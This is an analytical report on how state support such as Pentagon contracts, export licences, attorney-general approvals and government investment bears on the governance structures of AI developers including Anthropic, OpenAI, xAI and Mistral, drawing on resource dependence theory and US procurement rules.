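# How government contracts and licences shape the governance structures of AI companies

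## AI companies' governance and the kinds of state support

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell to governments and need official permission for some of what they do with their models. OpenAI also needed the consent of two US state attorneys general before it could take its present legal form, and some governments invest in technology companies. State support here means anything of this sort that a company needs and a state can grant or withhold. The power to withhold it gives the state influence over decisions that the company would otherwise make alone.

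A company's governance structure determines who makes those decisions. It consists of the legal form, the share classes, the board and its committees, and the safety framework. The safety framework is the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In an ordinary corporation, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 explanation of its own governance, describes how directors are tied to investors because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and because companies often pay them in stock. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to weaken those ties.

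### The public benefit corporation

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that neither the statute nor case law explains how directors should strike that balance when the interests conflict. The stated benefit also does not create a duty to members of the public, so an outsider who thinks the board has neglected it cannot sue.

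The form therefore lets a board give up profit but does little to make it do so. A board facing a government's demand could use that freedom to turn down a lucrative military contract because the work would harm people, or to sign it because national defence is a public good.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that holds a special share and uses it to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust has five trustees at full strength, and none has a financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, that majority was four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The rest of the voting power depends on share class, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration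 Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Election and removal of the board majority | None |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | None |
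| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share, with one vote each. Class A holders together have the remaining 49.9% of the vote, so they would lose to the founders even if they all voted the same way, and they have no say over the Trust's four seats.

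Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees objected to a contract or a model release, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them and rely on the new directors to do so. Even a majority of the board may not be enough. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed for some board decisions to require either the consent of one investor-elected director or 61% of the board's votes, and four of seven directors make up only 57%.

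The Trust can also lose its powers. The original design let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in the newsletter thezvi, concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees are well protected from public-market investors but much less protected from the people who run the company.

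Anthropic begins a 450-day transition out of founder control if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers.

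### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. It has this power through special voting rights because its 26% stake at the time of the restructuring was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

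The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety practices at both organisations. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, confirms that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. On paper, this power is more direct than any the LTBT has. OpenAI's charter also requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, whereas Anthropic's lets its directors decide how to weigh the mission against other interests.

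The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have largely the same directors, which weakens the nonprofit's oversight because a director who has approved a government contract at the company is unlikely to reverse it at the nonprofit. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also joined the Group's board except Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who attends as a non-voting observer. OpenAI planned to have one more director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. David Vélez and Robin Vince later joined both boards, the Foundation announced.

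The two companies also differ in how freely they chose their structures. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the Ben & Jerry's paper, told Fortune that Anthropic could have had any structure it wanted, while OpenAI's nonprofit origin limited every later step (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the company's new structure. State officials thus helped shape OpenAI's governance and had no comparable role at Anthropic.

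The label "Class N" causes confusion because OpenAI and Anthropic use it for different kinds of shares. OpenAI's Class N shares give its nonprofit control of the company, while Anthropic's are non-voting shares held by business partners such as Google and Amazon.

### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI is part of SpaceX. Neither has a trust or nonprofit above it that can choose its directors, so the parent company makes the final decision on a government's demand. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, while Anthropic's plan spread it among seven founders.

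A parent company can support an AI unit through the loss of a government contract that would hurt a stand-alone company. But the parent may also have other business with the same government, which officials can use to put pressure on the AI unit. SpaceX launches satellites for the US military and Alphabet sells cloud computing to federal agencies, so an official who wants something from either company's AI unit can bring up those contracts too.

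### Four kinds of state support

States support AI companies by buying from them, giving them permission, approving their legal form and providing capital. The table shows the usual pattern, mostly for the United States.

| Kind of support | Who grants it | For how long | How the state can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Defence, intelligence and civilian agencies | Often a first year, then yearly options | Decline the next option, end the contract for the government's convenience, or exclude the supplier |
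| Permission | The Commerce Department for exports; the Defense Department for most clearances to hold classified information | Typically four years for an export licence; no fixed term for a clearance | Suspend or revoke it, or require a licence where the company needed none before |
| Approval of legal form | State attorneys general, where a nonprofit is involved | One decision, with conditions that continue | Rarely possible afterwards; the state can go to court over a broken condition |
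| Capital | Finance or industry ministries, state funds, development banks | Until the state sells its shares or the loan falls due | Hold back the next instalment, refuse new money, or sell |

The timing of the state's influence varies considerably between kinds of support. An agency that buys a model has influence for as long as the company wants the next renewal, and the agency can usually end the contract even if the company has done nothing wrong. Licences work similarly, except that a company cannot look for another licensing authority as it could for another customer.

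When a company needs state approval to change its legal form, the state has most of its influence before it decides. Once the company has reorganised, the attorney general cannot easily undo the change and must rely on the conditions attached to the approval. The state regains influence whenever the company wants to change its form again. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure makes a stock market listing difficult.

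Of the four kinds of state support, capital varies most in how much influence it gives the state over a company. A grant leaves the state with little influence after the last payment, while a golden share, which gives the state vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to its stake, can last for decades after the money is spent.

### Protection from shareholders and protection from states

The designers of these structures were mainly worried about investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the structures' main purpose as isolating a company's decision-makers from pressure to maximise shareholder value. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt by stockholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

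A state that buys or licenses a model can influence the company without shareholder votes. It can put a term in a contract or leave a licence application unanswered, and the company must then decide whether to refuse the state's demands. Directors who refuse may cost the company revenue, and in an ordinary corporation angry stockholders could replace them. Anthropic's public stockholders cannot, so the board can refuse for longer, although nothing in the share structure replaces the lost income or the missing licence.

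Weiss doubts that formal control is enough even against private pressure. Whoever controls the capital, computing power or knowledge that a startup needs has informal influence over the people in charge of its mission, who may give way rather than let the company fail. Weiss writes about investors, large technology partners and founders, but the argument applies at least as well to a government that controls something the company cannot get elsewhere.

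In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control of the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate him, and most of its members lost their seats. The case shows how quickly formal control can fail when other people hold what the company needs, but no state was involved, so it cannot show how a board would respond to one. Employees might also help a company resist a government by threatening to leave if it complies.

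It is unclear whether the company should win such a dispute. Fried and Reiter call the people who guard these missions "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. When a company refuses a demand, the government can reasonably reply that officials who answer to voters should decide on the military use of a powerful technology, and that seven founders or five trustees have no mandate to do so. The company's answer is that a procurement official's demand may be lawful but unwise, and that a customer's bargaining power does not show whether the demand serves the public.

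Anthropic and OpenAI both have people with experience of government or national security in their governance structures. Anthropic's prospectus lists national security among the trustees' fields. When Anthropic announced the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, the Trust's chair spoke of geopolitical competition and governments' growing use of AI. OpenAI's directors include a retired US Army general, Paul Nakasone. Such experience helps a board understand what a government wants, but it gives the board no additional power to refuse. Anthropic's power to refuse was tested when it clashed with the Pentagon over military use, a dispute that *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions among the company's controversies.

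### What to judge

State support can affect a company's governance in three ways, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

Organisational form is the easiest to observe, because charters and share registers record it. The need for state support could change a company's legal form, its share classes or the rights to appoint its directors. OpenAI first planned to reduce its nonprofit to a minority stockholder without control, but the nonprofit kept control of the business after talks with the attorneys general.

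A company is independent of a state if its own governing bodies can refuse the state's demands and the company can carry on. A charter is poor evidence of independence, because a company could keep all its trustees and special shares while its directors quietly stopped considering refusal. Actual disagreements between the company and the state, and what each side gave up in them, are better evidence.

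Safety governance covers the safety framework, the committees that apply it and the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the developer's models. State support can strengthen or weaken safety governance. An attorney general may insist that a safety committee keep its power to halt a release, which limits the company's independence but improves its safety governance. A purchasing agency, however, may insist on uses that the usage policy forbids.

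An assessment of a particular company starts with how much it would lose if a state withdrew its support, and how hard that support would be to replace. The next step is to examine the state's contracts, clearances, licences, approvals and investments to identify which decisions each one moves from the company to the state. The last step is to review what companies did when a state withdrew or changed its support, and which protections held. A board can use that record to design protections against the next withdrawal.

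## Measuring how much a company depends on a state

Analysts often measure a company's dependence on a state by the share of its revenue that comes from government customers. By that measure, Anthropic barely depends on the US government, which supplies under 1% of its revenue, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, depends on it for a fifth. The share is easy to calculate, but it leaves out licences, business partners and reputation. A government can do far more damage to a company through these than by cancelling a contract.

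### Resource dependence theory

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Organisations have to get money, materials, customers and legal permission from others, who can ask for something in return. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that a supplier's control over an organisation grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it and the lack of alternatives.

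A resource can be important because of its size, as when one customer accounts for half of all sales. It can also be critical, meaning the organisation could not carry on without it. Pfeffer and Salancik give the example of electricity, which is a small part of an office's costs, but few offices could function without it. Similarly, an export licence costs little to apply for, but a company may be unable to sell abroad without one.

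Discretion is the supplier's freedom to decide who gets the resource and how they may use it. This freedom can come from owning the resource, controlling access to it or making the rules about it. Unlike most suppliers, governments can make rules for things they do not own, including a company's sales to private customers. Statutes and courts limit this discretion. An agency that must defend a refusal before a judge has less control over a company than one that can refuse without giving reasons.

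Alternatives matter because a supplier has little control over a company that can buy the same resource elsewhere, even if the resource is critical. A company can look for other customers, but only the state can grant it a licence.

The dependence can also be mutual. In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (2005), Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski distinguished how much two parties need each other from how unequal that need is. Among US public companies, they found more mergers between industries that needed each other, but fewer where the need was one-sided. They argued that the stronger side has little reason to give up its advantage. By the same logic, a government is unlikely to sign away its power over an AI developer unless it needs the developer too.

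Salancik tested the theory on US defence contractors in *Interorganizational Dependence and Responsiveness to Affirmative Action* (1979). He studied their responses to an enquiry about their programmes for employing women, when the government was pressing contractors to improve them. Companies that relied more on government sales tended to respond more fully, though less so where the government also relied on the company. The study is old and shows only a correlation, but it concerned an internal policy unrelated to the weapons the government was buying. An AI company's usage policy could come under similar pressure.

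### Four counts

The theory can be turned into a procedure. An analyst picks one state and one period, then makes four counts.

| Count | What to measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revenue | Sales to the state's agencies, in money and as a share of all sales | Shows what the company would lose if the state stopped buying |
| Partner revenue | Sales made through companies that are themselves contractors to the state | These partners may drop the company to protect their own contracts |
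| Permissions | The share of all sales that the company could not make without the state's permission | Shows how much the state could stop without being a customer |
| Replacement time | How long the company would need to replace each kind of support, and how long its money would last | Separates a temporary loss from one that could force the company to give in |

Adding the first three counts together can count the same sale three times. When an agency buys a model through a cloud provider, for example, the sale is included in direct revenue, partner revenue and the sales that depend on permission. A better way to combine the counts is to estimate the monthly revenue that the state could stop for each kind of support, then multiply it by the number of months the company would need to replace that revenue.

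A measure of how much a company could lose does not show how likely the state is to cause that loss. The likelihood depends on the state's legal discretion, how much it needs the company and what its officials want. Assessing these factors takes judgement, which a single percentage for "dependence" would hide.

### Anthropic and the US government

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most an agency can spend, not a promised payment. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, so the ceiling for the full two years equals about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue.

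Even this overstates the contract's importance, because it compares two years of possible spending with three months of revenue. Spread evenly, the ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of third-quarter revenue. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, and a year's share of the ceiling would have been 2.2% of that. The contract shrank about fifteenfold relative to revenue because revenue grew, while the Pentagon's legal powers stayed the same.

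In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw and Mint reported on, Anthropic said that all government agencies together accounted for less than 1% of its annual revenue. If that year was 2025, the amount is under $46 million. In the same draft, the company warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the government's actions against it, citing the president's order that federal agencies stop using its models, the Defense Department's designation of it as a supply chain risk, and the export restrictions of June 2026.

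The two statements are compatible because most of the revenue at risk comes from private customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation over the designation ends. A bank choosing a model for the next three years may prefer one that the government is not trying to exclude.

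Companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to list anything that might happen. Anthropic's warning does not include a figure for the loss, and its quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion after the government took all three actions. Growth was slower than in the previous quarter, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competing models and the season. Some customers may have left or never signed, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published revenue.

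Anthropic earned much more through partners than directly from government contracts. It made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies are large government contractors, and they share a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft and Oracle. Losing about 2% of its sales through Amazon and Google would have cost Anthropic as much as losing every government contract.

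The 47% is an upper limit on what the government could affect in this way, because neither partner has to choose between all of its Claude sales and all of its federal work. Most of their customers have nothing to do with defence. Amazon and Google also have a reason to resist pressure to drop Anthropic, because they own stakes in it and earn fees on their Claude sales, about 16 cents per dollar by Reuters' calculation.

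The same partners supply much of Anthropic's computing power, which a count of revenue does not show. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on cloud computing with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It also rents capacity from SpaceX. A government that persuaded one of these suppliers to delay a data centre could hurt Anthropic without affecting its sales, so an analyst should check the suppliers' government contracts too.

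A state can cause the largest loss by restricting what a company is permitted to do. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, so foreign revenue alone would have understated how much an export rule could put at risk.

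A government can reduce Anthropic's revenue far more by restricting its sales than by ending its own purchases. If those purchases make up one percent of annual revenue, stopping all of Anthropic's sales for four days would cost it more than losing the government as a customer for a year. This is the extreme case, since the June restrictions covered only two models. Restrictions could also go beyond exports. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes warnings in Anthropic's prospectus that future orders or laws could stop it from serving customers linked to China, require technical controls on access and limit how it deploys its models.

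Anthropic could replace some kinds of support much faster than others. Its quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, or almost $60 million a day, so it could replace $25 million a quarter from the Pentagon with less than a day of growth. Replacing a cloud partner would take much longer, because the new partner would need the computing capacity and the sales staff. Anthropic could not replace the US government as the source of an export licence unless it moved its research, staff and chips to another country, which the United States would probably try to prevent.

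A company with large savings can keep operating while it negotiates or goes to court. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so it could have paid them for seven quarters with no revenue. This estimate is rough because some costs would fall along with sales, and because the company has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly seven times what it held. Still, few companies could survive even one year without revenue, and a board with that much money can afford to contest a short interruption.

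The results suggest that Anthropic could refuse a demand from the Pentagon at little direct cost if the government only ended the contract. This no longer holds if the government uses its other powers to punish the refusal. Directors who look only at the contract would miss this risk, because the contract may be tiny even though the government controls permissions that the whole company needs.

Dependence on government permissions is not necessarily bad. Governments license dangerous exports to protect the public, and a company that could ignore licensing decisions could also ignore justified ones. The objection to this dependence is strongest when officials use a power granted for one purpose to win a dispute about something else.

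### SpaceX, Palantir and Mistral

SpaceX is the clearest case of a company that owns a large AI developer and sells heavily to one state. The federal government accounted for 25.2% of its revenue in 2023, 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026), which takes the figures from the company's filing. No other customer reached 10%. Total revenue rose from $10.4 billion to $18.7 billion over those years, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Federal sales therefore grew by about half, from $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion, even as their share of revenue fell.

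The totals include xAI and the social network X, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes, so the government's share of the rocket and satellite business alone is probably higher. The whole group's share has probably fallen again since. Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports revenue of $14.58 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $7.56 billion came from the AI division, much of it from renting computing capacity to companies such as Anthropic. At their 2025 quarterly average, federal sales would have made up about 7% of that quarter's revenue.

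Renting out data centres would not have made SpaceX less exposed to the government in that case, because the company still cannot launch rockets without licences from the Federal Aviation Administration or run its satellite network without spectrum licences from the Federal Communications Commission. It lists delays to either kind of licence among its main risks.

The government also needs SpaceX, its primary launch provider, because another company would take years to build the same capacity. This gives SpaceX a protection that Anthropic lacks. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute began. If that is accurate, Anthropic's models were much easier to replace than SpaceX's rockets would be, although the Pentagon had an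 interest in making the change sound easy.

SpaceX also warns of a reputational risk. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), the company fears that foreign governments and commercial customers will avoid it because it seems too close to the US government or military. Anthropic, by contrast, fears that its quarrel with the same government will drive customers away. A developer can thus lose private business whether it accepts or refuses a state's demands.

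Palantir, whose data software the US military and intelligence agencies use, relies on the state even more. US government agencies supplied about $1.9 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly 41%. Palantir does not train frontier models, but it builds other companies' models into its products. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Such an agreement makes the company more dependent on the Army. It also makes the Army more dependent on the company, because switching suppliers would mean replacing software its staff already use.

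Palantir also shows why the share of a company's revenue that comes from a government is not enough to establish that government's influence. Palantir set out to serve Western governments and their armed forces, so its willingness to do military work is not evidence that the government changed the company's policies. Its large federal revenue would become important if it ever wanted to refuse such work.

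A smaller state can matter a lot to a smaller company, such as Mistral, a French developer of AI models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its services use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Bpifrance, the state's investment bank, is also a shareholder. Mistral's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, was about $400 million in February 2026. A contract paying $100 million a year, the yearly average of the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon contract, would have equalled a quarter of that. France has not published what it pays Mistral, so the comparison illustrates only how the same money gives a state more influence over a smaller supplier.

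If France stopped being a customer, Mistral could also lose sales elsewhere. It offers other European governments an alternative to American suppliers, and they might ask why its home government no longer trusted it. But France has no other domestic developer of similar standing, so dropping Mistral would undermine its policy of relying less on American technology. As long as France keeps that policy, Mistral has a stronger bargaining position than one would infer from its revenue.

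### Evidence from other government contractors

There are too few frontier developers, and they have sold to governments for too short a time, for statistical studies of how contracts affect their governance. Researchers have studied contractors in other industries, mostly US public companies. Their main difficulty is showing that contracts cause differences in governance, because companies that were already well run or well connected may win more contracts.

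In *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency* (2021), Delphine Samuels links federal contract awards to the financial reporting of US public companies and finds that transparency increases when companies become government contractors. Her explanation is that contractors have to improve their accounting systems and controls because the government needs reliable cost records from its suppliers, and managers with better information can then report better information to investors.

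Following companies as they become contractors is more informative than comparing contractors with other companies, because it removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups. Other explanations are still possible. A company that plans to expand might hire a stronger finance team and bid for government work in the same year, and its reports could improve even if the contract had no effect. Samuels' evidence supports a real effect of contracts, but less firmly than an experiment that assigned contracts at random would.

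The theory predicts that companies dependent on a state will look for directors who understand it. In *Do Some Outside Directors Play a Political Role?*, Anup Agrawal and Charles Knoeber (2001) found that among large US manufacturers, directors with political experience were more common at companies that sold more to the government. This fits the theory, but it would also appear if such directors helped their companies win the sales.

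Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So found evidence for that second explanation in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013). They classified the boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by their directors' past political positions. They then compared the companies' federal contracts before and after the 1994 election, in which Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. Companies with Republican connections gained contracts and those with Democratic connections lost them. The differences were large and remained after the researchers controlled for industry and other company characteristics.

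This design is fairly convincing because the companies had chosen their directors before they knew who would win the election. It shows that directors' connections help companies win contracts, but does not show whether contracts change boards. A company that notices this might then appoint directors for their connections, in which case the state would have affected its governance without requiring any change.

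Connections can also affect a contract after its award. *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Denes and Ran Duchin, 2021) used the sudden deaths and resignations of US politicians to study the effect of losing a connection. It concludes that connected companies bid low and later renegotiate for more money and easier deadlines. David Schoenherr's *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (2019) found that South Korean state-owned firms run by the new president's associates gave more contracts to companies whose chief executives belonged to the same network, and that those companies then did the work worse. Both studies suggest that a connected director can weaken the state's control over its supplier, whereas the usual worry is that the supplier loses its independence from the state.

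Samuels' finding applies only partly to AI developers. Her explanation depends on the government checking a supplier's costs, which it does most closely when it pays based on those costs. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement and cost accounting rules. Many agencies also buy AI models as commercial products at a set price. Developers on such terms have less reason to rebuild their accounts for the government.

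Better accounts would not necessarily improve safety governance, because a developer can record its costs accurately and still test its models badly. Agencies might improve safety governance if they asked for test results and incident records as insistently as they ask for cost data, since a company that had to produce these for one customer could also give them to its board. No study of contractors in other industries has tested this.

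The evidence on connected directors applies more easily to AI companies, because agencies choose among AI suppliers much as they choose among others. It does not show that such directors will protect a company in a serious conflict with the government. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, to its board in February 2026, and the president ordered agencies to stop using its models later that month. One case cannot refute an average across hundreds of companies, but those companies were competing for contracts, not disputing the terms of military use.

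All of these studies concern purchases, so they do not show how companies change when a state controls permission for most of their sales. That control is the largest exposure at Anthropic and a major one at SpaceX. An analyst can compare an individual developer's charter, safety framework and usage policy before and after a contract or licence, and check whether developers without similar support made the same changes at the same time. If they did, competition or new technology is a likelier cause than the state.

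## What a government contract lets the state decide

A large AI developer may lose little money if it loses a government contract, but the terms bind it for as long as the contract runs. They can specify what the customer may do with a model, who may test it and how soon the company must report a change. The company would otherwise leave some of these decisions to its executives, its board or a safety committee.

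### Three types of contract

Most US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a set of standard rules and clauses. It has a shorter set of terms for commercial products, which agencies can use for AI models. Under those terms, neither side can change the contract without the other's written agreement. The government, but not the supplier, can end the contract at any time for its own convenience, and then owes only for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. If the two sides disagree about what the contract allows, the supplier must keep working until the dispute is resolved, so a developer that suspects misuse cannot simply switch the model off.

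Other transaction agreements, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Defense Department uses them mainly for prototypes, and it can often move to full production with the same supplier without a new competition. The two sides negotiate nearly all the terms, including who may end the agreement and why. Procurement law therefore allowed Anthropic to ask for exceptions and the Pentagon to refuse them.

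The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates basic terms and prices with suppliers on its Multiple Award Schedule so that other agencies can place orders without negotiating them again. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025, and state and local governments can buy from it too, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A developer on the schedule gains many possible customers at once, but GSA can change the terms of sale to all of them with one clause.

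Companies seem to prefer agreements they can negotiate. Bowne (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size and defence experience. The questions covered the speed of awards, intellectual property, trust in the Defense Department to use AI ethically and comfort with lethal uses. Bowne then interviewed some of the participants about the reasons for their answers.

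The firms regarded the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting process. They wanted quick awards and flexible, negotiated contracts that would let them develop a product in stages with its users. They disliked fixed requirements and rules not found in the commercial market. Bowne concludes that other transaction agreements suit these firms best, and also recommends that the department work with industry, academia and international partners on an ethical framework for military AI.

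Bowne's study records what firms said they wanted, which may differ from what they would sign, and it predates the frontier developers' Pentagon agreements. Firms that dislike defence work may also have been less willing to take part. Still, the study helps explain why companies objected when the government began writing standard AI terms that left them less to negotiate.

### The federal rules on AI purchases

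In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and be politically neutral, with no partisan judgements built in by its developer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains to agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending and purchasing.

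Under the memo, every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. They must ask the supplier for its usage policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. They may also ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought advised against demanding a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

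The memo also directs agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A default termination is worse for the supplier than a termination for convenience, because it puts a failure on the supplier's record. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo to its purchasing in May 2026. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow the principles there too. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

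GSA published a draft of its own clause in March 2026, revised it in June after heavy criticism from industry and issued the final text on 28 September, effective from 19 October. The final text is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's published regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) states that contracting officers can add such changes to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", so the supplier should get something in return. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedules through an update on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley.

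The final clause no longer lists the two principles and instead requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the change reflected how unworkable the earlier requirement was. But GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use this undefined phrase to reject a supplier whose model gave answers they disliked.

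The Pentagon set its own policy in a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) interprets this as holding military AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force.

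### Which decisions the clauses move

A company's executives normally set its usage policy, but an "any lawful use" term lets the customer decide which uses are permitted. The March draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have extended this kind of term to civilian agencies. The contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The draft would have barred the model from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but it would not have required the supplier to retrain the model.

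GSA abandoned that licence in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised draft limited use to the purposes defined in the contract or order and to features that the supplier sold commercially. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause still overrides any conflicting commercial terms. A company's usage policy is therefore safest when the agency has ordered nothing that the policy forbids. If an order plainly includes a forbidden use, the company would do better to object before accepting the order.

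Contracts also affect when a developer can change or withdraw a model, a decision normally made by its product managers or, when safety is the reason, its safety committee. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the final clause requires a contractor to give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and to pass on, within five business days, any news that a developer is retiring one. The company still makes the decision, but emergency changes have separate rules, so a committee that wants to withdraw a dangerous model quickly needs to know which rules apply.

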